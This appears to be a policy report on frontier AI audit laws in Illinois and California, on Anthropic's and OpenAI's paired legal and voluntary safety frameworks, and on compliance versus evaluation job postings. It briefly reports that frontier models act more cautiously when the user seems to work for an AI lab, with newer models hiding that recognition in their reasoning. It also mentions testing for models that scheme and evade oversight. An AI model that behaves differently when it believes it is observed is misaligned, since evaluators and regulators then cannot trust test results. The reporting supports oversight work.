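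The department has expanded a specialist team before. In testimony published by the New York State Assembly, a former head of its innovation division described tripling the headcount of the team that regulates virtual currency companies. That team also issued 11 pieces of guidance, each adding to what compliance staff at those companies read and apply.

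## Illinois SB 315 and California's audit measures: work for outside auditors

California and New York rely on officials, whistleblowers and the public to notice when a developer breaks its own framework. Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, will also make large frontier developers pay an outside auditor to check their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois was the third state to regulate these developers and the first to require a yearly independent audit.

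California has since passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. A bill introduced in December 2026 would go much further than Illinois SB 315 and put evaluators inside the companies.

### What the Illinois audit involves

The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that covers frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and public statements about risk. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to examine them unless the company's framework includes commitments on them.

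Illinois will not license auditors, but the text published by the Illinois General Assembly requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet the experience requirement with a few contractors, but it would need to have worked with them before the audit. This gives interested firms a reason to recruit specialists during 2027.

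The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. The Act doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, whereas the EU Code bars external evaluators from depending financially on the developer.

The developer must hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published under the Act. It can require auditors to read sensitive documents on its premises without taking notes or copies. The access clause mentions neither interviews with staff nor use of the model, which could be a serious gap. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI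 development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

The auditor's report must contain:

- a statement of whether the developer substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has put senior staff in charge and given them enough authority;
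- the names of the people who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest;
- the method and the kinds of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

Once the report arrives, the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted version with a summary, and to send that version to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It must keep the full version for as long as it offers a frontier model, plus five years.

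A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. An unfavourable audit carries no penalty of its own, but it would give the Attorney General a signed account of where the developer failed to follow its own framework, which is itself a violation.

The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The duty to have a framework begins on the same day as the audit duty, so auditors will have little to examine at first, and the earliest reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. Before then, Illinois could accept a federal standard in place of its own rules, but only if that standard requires equivalent independent audits. Congress could still override the state law without requiring any audits.

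### How a weak evaluation could pass

Because the audit covers only procedure, a developer could pass it with a weak test. For example, the developer might commit in its framework to have evaluators test every new model on 20 hacking tasks before release, and to add safeguards if the model solves at least half. The framework might not specify tools or the number of attempts.

An evaluator gives the new model one attempt at each task, with a simple prompt and no scaffolding. The model solves six tasks, or 30%. The internal safety board reviews the result, records that it is below the threshold and approves the release. The system card accurately reports the score.

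| Question | Compliance auditor | Technical evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Did the test take place before release, on the right model? | Yes, according to the logs | Yes |
| Did the company apply its own threshold? | Yes, 30% is below 50% | Yes, but the score depends on how it ran the test |
| Is the sample large enough? | The framework promised 20 tasks and the company ran 20 | No, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52% |
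| Did the test bring out the model's full ability? | The framework made no promise about this | No, the model had one attempt and no tools |
| Conclusion | Substantial compliance | The test cannot show that the model is below the threshold |

If the model had a 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt, five independent attempts would raise its expected score to about 83%, well above the company's danger threshold. The auditor could get the wrong impression of the model's safety even if they carried out the audit correctly.

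A technically skilled auditor might notice the problem and mention it. The auditor could also object if the company claimed publicly that its model could not carry out cyberattacks, because the audit covers misleading statements. But the Act requires recommendations about compliance, not an opinion on the quality of the tests. A signatory to the EU Code would have a harder time defending this evaluation to EU regulators, since the Code sets standards for elicitation and statistics.

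A good evaluation could also fail the audit. If the team replaced the 20 tasks with a harder, more realistic test but forgot to update the framework, the auditor would have to consider whether this was a material deviation. The company can avoid this by publishing the change with a justification, so it needs someone to tell the compliance staff whenever researchers improve a test.

*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford HAI policy brief, suggests three questions that address the technical problem more directly: what exactly is the claim, what did the test measure, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim? *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits that would address such questions. Auditors with deep access to non-public information would verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. Under the Illinois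 Act, a developer could commission such an audit but doesn't have to.

### Laws and proposals in California

California's approach goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its principles on "trust but verify". SB 53 left most of the verification for later. The state now has several measures at different stages.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on audits |
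|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Law, signed in September 2026 | The state will recognise independent verification organisations; using one is voluntary |
| AB 1405 | Law, signed in September 2026 | From 2029, anyone who audits AI must join a state register and meet standards on independence and reporting |
| Executive Order N-9-26 | In force since 18 September 2026; directs state agencies | Agencies must implement the two laws faster and recommend further measures |
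| Recommendations under the order | Published on 18 November 2026; no legal force | Would make independent testing and verification mandatory |
| AB 1 | Bill, introduced on 7 December 2026 | Would place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers |

California legislators amended SB 813 and AB 1405 to work together, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) says the criteria for recognising verification organisations are due on 1 May 2027. A developer that uses one of these organisations gets a limited legal benefit. If someone later sues over harm from its AI, the audit is relevant to liability but does not settle it. This may persuade developers with a lot to lose in court to pay for an audit, though it is hard to predict how many will.

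AB 1405 regulates the auditors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version listed the circumstances in which a registered auditor could disclose a client's information, such as an official inquiry by a regulator, a consultation with another registered auditor, or a review of the auditor's work by a professional body. Accountants work under similar rules, so the drafters seem to have had in mind a profession with its own peer review and ethics. Registration will create some administrative work for audit firms, and possibly for research organisations if the state counts their model tests as audits.

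Under the November recommendations, California would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent parties would test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

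AB 1 (the ASSURE Act) would turn some of these ideas into law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes a duty to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before both internal use and release. The bill's strictest duties would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, a test that would replace SB 53's revenue test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a detailed reading of the bill, adds that the computing threshold for a frontier model would fall to 10^25 operations, the same figure as in the EU. More companies would therefore need compliance staff.

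News coverage such as *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) calls the people placed inside developers auditors, but the bill calls them "embedded evaluators", which suggests more technical work. The state would assign them, so a developer could not choose a lenient one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed embedded outside evaluators on 12 September, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings.

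AB 1 has influential backers, including Attorney General Bonta and the Assembly's Speaker, but it could change a great deal before a vote, so a developer that recruits for it now risks hiring for requirements that may never become law. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027. California laws normally take effect the following January, so AB 1 might not apply until 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators agree to make it urgent.

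### Three kinds of staff

Most of the Illinois work suits auditors trained in assurance, who could come from financial auditing or information security. They know how to sample records, test whether a control works, deal with conflicts of interest and support a conclusion with evidence. Illinois auditors also need access to a few technical evaluators, who can judge whether a test supports the company's conclusion. The evaluators under AB 1 would probably need this skill themselves. SB 813's verification organisations may need both kinds of staff, depending on the criteria the state adopts.

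Developers need staff to prepare for audits and respond to them. Before the audit, someone has to match every promise in the framework to a record and look for gaps, perhaps by running a practice audit. During the audit, a coordinator answers requests, finds the right engineers and supervises access to confidential documents. Afterwards, a lawyer and an evaluator have 30 days to agree on redactions. A company's internal audit department, if it has one, could do much of this work.

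As a rough estimate, suppose six developers need an Illinois audit and each audit takes 200 person-days, 150 from assurance staff and 50 from technical experts. That would be 1,200 person-days a year, or about five and a half full-time jobs, fewer than one and a half of them for technical experts. At $2,000 a day, each audit would cost $400,000, well below the maximum penalty for skipping it.

AB 1 could require far more technical staff than the Illinois audits. If its lower thresholds covered ten developers and the state placed three evaluators in each, the state would need 30 full-time evaluators, more than 20 times the number of technical experts in the Illinois example. All these figures are assumptions. The Illinois audits could easily take three times as long, but even then they would need only about four technical experts.

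### Who could do the work

Accounting firms are obvious candidates for the Illinois audits. They have assurance staff and independence procedures, and many sell reports on whether a technology company's security controls work. They would need to add expertise in frontier model safety, which they can hire by contract. A large firm may have to turn down the work if it holds a financial interest in a developer.

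Evaluation nonprofits such as Transluce, an independent AI lab that studies how models behave, have the technical skill but may have little experience of formal auditing. They may also prefer research to checking company records. A partnership between an accounting firm and a nonprofit would meet the Illinois requirements more easily than either would alone.

A new group focused on AI evaluation launched in New York in September with United Nations officials present, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), an article first published by CalMatters. The same month, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators. The letter shows interest in the field, but many of the signatories have other jobs and may not want to become auditors.

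The evidence of a shortage comes mainly from people who do the work. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role it has no expertise in. On this view, an auditor would have to recruit many of the same specialists as the developers, who can usually pay more. But Chiodo is describing a thorough technical audit. The Illinois audit is narrower and needs fewer specialists, so it could go ahead despite a shortage of frontier evaluators.

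The technical work is also getting harder. In August, Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who appears to be talking to them. The average effect was small, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI lab. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. An embedded evaluator would have to design tests around this problem, while a compliance auditor could ignore it unless the developer's framework promised to address it.

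### Are procedural audits worth the effort?

The first argument for the Illinois audit is that self-reporting is a weak safeguard. The law firm Akerman pointed out before the bill became law that California and New York have no clear mechanism yet for verifying that developers follow their frameworks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as part of a wider shift towards independent verification.

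An auditor can see records that the public cannot. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project had to infer from public documents which safeguards OpenAI had in place. An auditor could have checked the release settings and asked for the company's written interpretation of its framework. The yearly report on internal controls would also help a compliance officer who lacks the authority to delay a release, because the auditor must report that lack of authority if it is a weakness in the company's controls.

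Critics can reply that the audit may create false confidence. Few readers of a summary that reports "substantial compliance" will check whether the underlying tests were good, and a company can make its audit easier by promising less. The audit may also force a company's best evaluators to stop testing models to explain old results to accountants. False confidence seems the more serious problem, because even if each of the six developers in the earlier example lost 30 days of its evaluators' time a year, the total would be 180 days, less than one full-time job.

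*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a LessWrong post, criticised evaluations partly for depending on regulations that did not exist. A commenter replied that regulations do exist, and that evaluators' work had often helped to get them passed and implemented. SB 315 supports the reply, although its audit requires action on a worrying test result only if the developer's own framework does.

Independence is another weak point. Bauer-Kahan told CalMatters that evaluators admit to being careful about what they say because they want companies to let them back in. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor that hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. State assignment, as in AB 1, would remove much of this pressure but might introduce another, since evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff may come to see them as friends. Lilian Edwards,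 an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called Amodei's similar plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Moving evaluators between companies every year or so could help, but they would have to learn a new company's systems each time.

Many of these problems come from the lack of a common standard for the tests. Discussing California's two new laws, an expert quoted by the trade publication CIO Dive similarly said that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations. If California adopted the baseline standards recommended in November, and they covered elicitation and sample size, an ordinary compliance auditor could catch the weak hacking test described above just by checking that the standard required five attempts and the log recorded one. Technical experts would still have to write and update that standard, but a few could do so for every developer.

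## Anthropic and OpenAI: separate documents for the law and for internal safety policy

Anthropic and OpenAI both published safety frameworks in 2023. When laws began to require such a framework, each company wrote a second document for legal compliance rather than expanding the existing one and sending it to regulators. Each kept its first framework as its own policy.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It said it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what it considers best practice. In February, Anthropic (2026) said its compliance documents also address the RAISE Act and the EU rules.

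OpenAI followed with its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. By then SB 53 had been in force for almost five months, and OpenAI had already defended its reading of the Preparedness Framework in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

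### Which risks each document covers

The table compares the two pairs of documents, using version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, and the second version of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025.

| Risk | Anthropic: Frontier Compliance Framework | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
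| Chemical and biological weapons | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | No threshold | Covered; threat models still under research | Under research |
| Cyber offence | Covered | No threshold | Covered | Covered |
| Loss of control, including sabotage | Covered | Covered for AI systems in high-stakes settings | Covered; most risk tiers exploratory | Mostly under research |
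| Automated AI research | Not listed separately | Covered | Part of loss of control | Covered |
| Harmful manipulation | Covered | No threshold | Covered; no risk tiers yet | Not covered |

In both pairs, the legal document covers more kinds of risk and applies to smaller disasters. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), "catastrophic risk" refers to the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Where the law uses a different definition or requires more, Anthropic says it will respond "through separate documents", a phrase already in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* uses SB 53's lower thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion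 in damage.

A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 60 people would therefore count under OpenAI's legal document but not under its voluntary one. Attacks of that size take less skill than larger ones, so a weaker model might be able to help with one. Evaluators who had studied only the largest disasters would have to add smaller ones to their threat models.

Anthropic's two documents diverged further in February 2026, when the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that the rewrite removed nuclear and radiological risks and all references to cyber operations. Anthropic gave no explanation, but Williams and Freund suggest the company may have come to see these risks as unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The Frontier Compliance Framework still covers all three.

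Anthropic would need cyber evaluators even without the law. It sells a product that scans software for vulnerabilities, and it restricts what most customers can do with its models' hacking skills. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices, that it also assesses cybersecurity outside the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The law is more likely to have created the work on harmful manipulation. Anthropic did not mention manipulation when it announced the Frontier Compliance Framework in December, but listed it among the framework's risks in July 2026. Either the company added it in between, or the announcement left it out. The EU Code always counts manipulation as a systemic risk, while SB 53 does not mention it.

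OpenAI includes manipulation in its legal document but calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release may deal with influence operations better than testing before release. On that view, most of the work falls to staff who investigate misuse rather than to evaluators. If the AI Office insisted on the model evaluations that the Code requires for every systemic risk, OpenAI would need people who can measure how far a model shifts the beliefs of human volunteers. The company's voluntary policy does not call for this work.

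### What the legal documents leave out

The Frontier Governance Framework applies only to models that meet the legal definitions, which depend largely on computing power. OpenAI does not limit the Preparedness Framework in this way, so a small but unusually capable model might need testing under the voluntary policy alone.

OpenAI could also be more specific about safeguards. For example, it sorts models into three tiers for cyber risk and says it will apply "appropriate" safeguards, but does not list the safeguards for each tier. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the template for companies that want to follow the EU Code, is more specific. In it, a model reaches a cyber risk tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer must then protect the model's weights to a named security standard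 and check the identity of customers who want to use its advanced hacking abilities.

Unlike METR's template, OpenAI's public document has no sections on evaluation teams and their resources, and it does not specify how much time evaluators get before a release. Its only provision on outside experts is that the company "may" ask for their input. However, for EU purposes the document is a public summary of a longer Safety and Security Framework, so the AI Office may have details that the public does not.

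Anthropic's voluntary policy includes several things that SB 53 does not require. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report, in which it explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals such as ambitious research projects on security. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments, but that it will publicly grade its progress towards them. Williams and Freund initially disliked the rewritten policy, but came to see the Risk Reports and the roadmap as valuable for transparency.

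### Who is responsible

OpenAI splits its legal duties between two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53 in the United States, while OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for following the Code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, so the directors need someone who can explain test results to them. OpenAI does not say who does this, or whether the Irish company employs any evaluators.

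OpenAI's Legal function runs the process for updating the Frontier Governance Framework and decides which updates are needed. The Head of Preparedness, the Chief Compliance Officer and several others can propose changes. Material changes go to the Irish board and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how the company decides to release a model, so the two documents are not fully separate.

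Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of the voluntary policy. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, makes sure the work has enough resources, and receives reports of possible violations. The officer and the chief executive give final approval to each Risk Report. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

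The policy does not put this officer in charge of legal compliance. Anthropic's announcement of the Frontier Compliance Framework does not name a responsible officer or a subsidiary that carries the EU duties. However, the company has advertised for a compliance officer to run its programme for AI regulation. The job is in a separate department from the Responsible Scaling team, though the job notice describes the two as close partners.

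### One set of tests, several documents

The companies' texts suggest that the same evaluators supply results for both documents, while lawyers and compliance staff adapt those results for regulators. The evidence is clearest at OpenAI, whose Frontier Governance Framework defines the upper two tiers for cyber risk, and for biological and chemical risk, in almost the same words that the Preparedness Framework uses for "High" and "Critical" capability. A hacking test that shows a model has reached High therefore also places it in Tier 2, and evaluators don't have to repeat the test.

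OpenAI also combines some of the reporting. It treats the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report as one type of document and publishes details of the same assessments in its system cards. Staff still have to prepare a fuller version for the AI Office.

Anthropic's internal experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Reports. Williams and Freund write that the information in these reports looks broadly consistent with what California expects in quarterly summaries and what the EU expects in Model Reports. When Anthropic backed the EU Code, it said that the frameworks the Code requires build on the Responsible Scaling Policy.

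How much work this saves depends partly on the timetable. Each year, Anthropic normally has to send California four summaries of the risks from internal use. It also publishes two to four Risk Reports and may have to send the AI Office two updates on its most capable model. Starting afresh for each document would mean eight to ten assessments a year, but four rounds could supply them all if the company lined up the dates.

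Two documents still mean extra work. In the earlier example of testing a model for cyber risk, the developer needed 140 person-days, 20 of them for the roles closest to compliance. If a second framework added ten days of writing and checking, the total would rise by about 7%, but the time spent on compliance would rise by half. Someone also has to compare the two sets of documents, because a Risk Report that describes a danger as serious would be awkward evidence against a company that had called the same danger minor in a legal filing.

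The split may also create some work for auditors. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Neither this review nor the Illinois audit covers whether the company's conclusions were right. One firm could do both, but it would have to check two documents.

Neither OpenAI's legal framework nor Anthropic's voluntary policy gives the size of the company's evaluation team or describes how evaluators divide their time. Separate teams could still form later, most likely for risks such as manipulation that regulators prioritize more than the company does in its own policy.

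### Google, xAI, Microsoft and Meta

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added manipulation, misalignment and internal use to its existing Frontier Safety Framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine AI companies. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google appears to have no separate compliance framework, based on Kira Nolan's comparison in *OpenAI Mapped Its Safety Stack to the Law*, an article on the site TensorFeed. If so, Google's evaluators work from a single set of definitions, but each promise in the Frontier Safety Framework may carry legal risk.

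Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's legal document are both titled Frontier Governance Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Microsoft's framework alongside the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework, so the two documents may serve different purposes.

METR also lists Meta's Frontier AI Framework, while *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* discusses a newer Meta document, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The experts who contributed to the AI Safety Index credited Meta with more detailed threat modelling but recommended that it set up a way to audit its framework.

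xAI's Risk Management Framework came off worse. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure that connects a breach of xAI's thresholds to decisions about release, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so it may have staff that outsiders cannot see. Still, if the finding is right, a developer can publish a framework without hiring many people to carry it out.

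### Does the split protect ambitious policies or weaken binding ones?

One argument for separate documents is that a company can be more ambitious when a broken promise does not lead to a penalty. Anthropic's own record shows why this matters. In October 2024 Anthropic reported several lapses under the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy:

- It had finished a round of evaluations three days late, partly because its teams were improving their elicitation.
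- Some other evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts.
- It had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with a test it considered better, without clearly having the right to do so.

Under a framework that SB 53 made binding, each lapse could have led to a penalty, even though two of the three arguably improved the evaluations. Anthropic responded to the lapses by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. A lawyer worried about penalties might have advised the company not to promise any interval and to say less about its mistakes.

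Williams and Freund explain that, under Anthropic's old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a high threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to reach that finding. Legal penalties could add to that pressure on evaluators. A voluntary Risk Report, in which the company can admit to a high risk and explain why it is going ahead anyway, may produce a more candid assessment.

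The argument against the split is that the company can keep its ambitious language in the document it is free to change and put as little as possible in the one that binds it. Nolan calls this the main danger of having two documents. OpenAI describes its legal framework as "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements", and much of the framework's wording is cautious. For instance, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, but does not promise to do so in future.

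The voluntary policies have not stayed as ambitious as the first argument implies they would. In February 2026, two months after publishing its legal framework, Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Anthropic's stated reason was unrelated to compliance: pausing alone would let less careful competitors take the lead. Even if the commitment had been in a binding framework, Anthropic could have dropped it, as long as it did so publicly. Having separate documents may have made the decision easier, but there is no sign that it caused the decision.

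OpenAI's documents fit the second argument better than Anthropic's. OpenAI's legal framework covers more risks than its Preparedness Framework but commits the company to few specific actions. Anthropic's legal document still covers risks that its voluntary policy dropped, so it is hard to call the legal document the weaker of the two. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were the more modest ones that mirrored industry practice, so the legal minimum is not far below what these companies were already doing.

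SB 53 bans misleading statements, so a developer takes a legal risk if it claims to follow its voluntary policy while ignoring it. But it can change that policy whenever it likes, which makes evaluators' jobs less secure when only the policy requires their work. Anthropic could end its Risk Reports by revising its Responsible Scaling Policy. To stop assessing cyber risk under its legal framework, it would have to publish and justify the change, and it would still have to satisfy the EU Code.

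## A compliance job and a research evaluation job compared

Job postings from Anthropic, OpenAI and other employers show how compliance roles and research evaluation roles differ in duties, qualifications and pay, but they don't show whether anyone was hired.

### The compliance officer in Dublin

Anthropic's *AI Compliance Officer* designs, builds and runs the company's compliance programme for frontier AI regulation in the EU and elsewhere, and reports to the Head of Integrity and Compliance. Anthropic wants its compliance to be "defensible to regulators, auditors, and our Board".

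Much of the work concerns compliance checks, or controls. The officer links each control to a specific legal duty, tests it on a fixed schedule, keeps it up to date, and carries out some second-line controls personally. The officer also prepares the company for audits and inspections, logs its contacts with regulators, reviews documents meant for them, and reports to the board. A separate legal team works out what new rules require, and the officer recommends how to prepare for them.

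Applicants for the compliance job need experience of running a compliance programme in a regulated industry, such as finance, medical devices or telecoms, and of dealing directly with regulators. Anthropic prefers at least eight years in regulatory compliance. It would like applicants to know how developers build and evaluate AI systems, but accepts people without a technical background. The duties don't include designing or running an evaluation. The salary is €200,000 to €255,000 a year.

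A copy of Anthropic's job notice *AI Compliance Officer* (2026) on the job site ZipRecruiter is dated 12 August, ten days after the AI Office gained the power to impose fines. Job sites often repost notices, so Anthropic may have started looking earlier. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic has filled the job. The officer will also build and lead a small team as the programme grows, so Anthropic expected to need more compliance staff, but it did not say how many or when.

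Other compliance roles are much more technical. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Product Lifecycle Assurance* works in the company's governance, risk and compliance (GRC) team. The manager oversees safety, deployment, security and legal reviews of products, and builds controls into the software that engineers use to launch them. This requires an understanding of complex computer systems. However, much of the job concerns how products handle user data, so OpenAI would probably need someone like this even without frontier AI rules.

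### Research posts

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies what advanced models can do and how to defend against them. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* describes experiments to elicit models' hacking abilities, simulations in which AI attackers compete against AI defenders, and tools that find and fix software vulnerabilities. Senior researchers help decide which problems to study. Applicants need deep expertise in cybersecurity and research experience with AI agents or other autonomous systems. The researchers also build demonstrations for policymakers, but Anthropic doesn't mention any legal duty the work must satisfy.

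In *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*, Google DeepMind sought two people to develop new ways to measure severe risks. It wanted applicants who were comfortable with research that has no achievable "right answer" and who would choose work by its value of information, meaning how much a result could improve a decision. A researcher on this team has good reason to skip a test whose result is obvious, while a compliance officer has to make sure someone runs it if the company promised to.

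A July version of Google DeepMind's notice, *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, DeepMind* (2026), requires five years of experience with deep learning or large models. Google prefers applicants with a PhD and publications at leading machine learning conferences.

Work at an outside evaluator can be more routine. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* runs models on tasks, checks the results and writes them up for readers who include regulators. METR wants an engineer who works quickly but notices small errors in the record of what a model did. It also expects this person to improve the tests.

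Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, which means appearing to cooperate while pursuing other goals and evading human oversight. Its *Research Scientist/Engineer* listing describes a job testing new models from several developers before release and reading thousands of transcripts to find unfamiliar behaviour. Apollo requires no formal background and welcomes self-taught applicants. METR relies heavily on practical tests in hiring, and its *Careers* page lists coding tests, take-home work and a trial of about two days in the office as possible steps.

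Hiring a self-taught evaluator could create a small compliance problem for a developer. The EU Code's example qualifications for evaluation teams include a PhD or equivalent experience, so the developer might have to document why the evaluator's experience was equivalent.

### Posts that combine the two kinds of work

The *Program Manager, Safety* at OpenAI makes sure that staff have reviewed each launch for safety risks. The manager tracks risks, safeguards, monitoring plans and decisions from early planning until after the launch, and runs programmes such as incident management. OpenAI wants someone who has worked closely with research teams and knows the regulatory guidelines on online content. The manager needs to understand what an unresolved test result means for a launch, but does not have to invent tests.

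Anthropic has advertised a similar post for its voluntary policy. In January, it sought a "pragmatic generalist" as *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy*, to help carry out and improve the policy. By July, it wanted someone to run the operations behind the policy, including a continuous cycle of capability evaluations, Risk Reports and checks on safeguards. The January notice, which offered $190,000 to $285,000, has closed, according to a copy on an investor's job site. Anthropic may have filled that post and created another, or it may have failed to fill it and rewritten the job.

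A third type of mixed post requires technical expertise in the risk itself. OpenAI's *Model Policy, Frontier Cyber Risk* (2026) is for a cybersecurity expert who sets rules for which requests a model should help with, turns them into evaluation criteria, and contributes to system cards. Many people who could do this job could also test models for dangerous abilities.

### The jobs side by side

The table compares four of the posts. The qualifications and pay come directly from the notices, but the rows on the main question, deadlines and success are partly inferred from the duties.

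| | Compliance officer, Anthropic | Cyber researcher, Anthropic | Evaluation staff, METR | Safety programme manager, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Can the company prove that it met its legal duties? | What can models do in cyberattacks, and what defences would help? | How capable and risky is this model? | Has someone dealt with every known risk before launch? |
| Product | Controls, records and documents for regulators | Experiments, tools and demonstrations | Test results and written analysis | Risk tables, plans and records of decisions |
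| Who sets the deadline | Lawmakers, regulators and the board | Mostly the team, except before a release | Developers with a release date, and METR itself | Product teams with a launch date |
| Qualifications | Experience of compliance in a regulated industry | Cybersecurity expertise and research on AI agents or other autonomous systems | Strong software engineering; research judgement is a bonus | Graduate degree or equivalent; complex projects with technical teams |
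| Place in the organisation | Reports to the Head of Integrity and Compliance | Frontier Red Team, in the Policy organisation | Technical staff; works with METR's leadership | Safety Systems team |
| Annual pay | €200,000–255,000 | $320,000–850,000 | $286,000–503,000 | $162,000–240,000, plus equity |
| Freedom to publish | None mentioned | Team has a research blog; some projects are sensitive | METR publishes evaluations but protects confidential information | None mentioned |
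| Success | An inspector finds complete evidence | The research changes how people prepare for attacks | Readers get a reliable result quickly | No launch goes ahead with an overlooked risk |

Both jobs involve some deadlines that staff don't control. A researcher can spend months on an open question, but has to follow the product team's timetable when a new model is nearly ready. Apollo's evaluation engineers run a new round of tests every couple of weeks, according to *Apollo Research AI safety evals is hiring across evals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A compliance officer's schedule may be more predictable, except when there is an incident or a request from a regulator.

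Reporting lines matter because, under the EU Code, the executive who monitors risk should be separate from research and product development. Anthropic's compliance officer fits this arrangement. Its Frontier Red Team is also outside the research organisation, although Anthropic may have put it in Policy for other reasons. Google DeepMind's evaluators belong to its AGI Safety and Alignment Team, alongside researchers who work on making future systems safe. They have close contact with other technical staff, but a clearer separation might fit the Code better if their results determine whether Google can release a model.

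Researchers have more freedom to publish than compliance officers do. Anthropic has published cyber evaluations of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on its blog for the Frontier Red Team's work. Apollo says it chooses its own research agenda and what it publishes, but it depends on developers for early access to their models, so confidentiality agreements could limit that freedom. A compliance officer writes mostly for regulators, auditors and directors, and would rarely have a reason to publish independently.

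### Pay

A compliance officer at one developer could have a higher base salary than a researcher at another. At $1.15 to the euro, Anthropic's compliance officer earns about $230,000 to $293,000, much less than its cyber researchers in San Francisco. But Google DeepMind's July notice lists a US base salary of $174,000 to $253,000, plus a bonus and equity.

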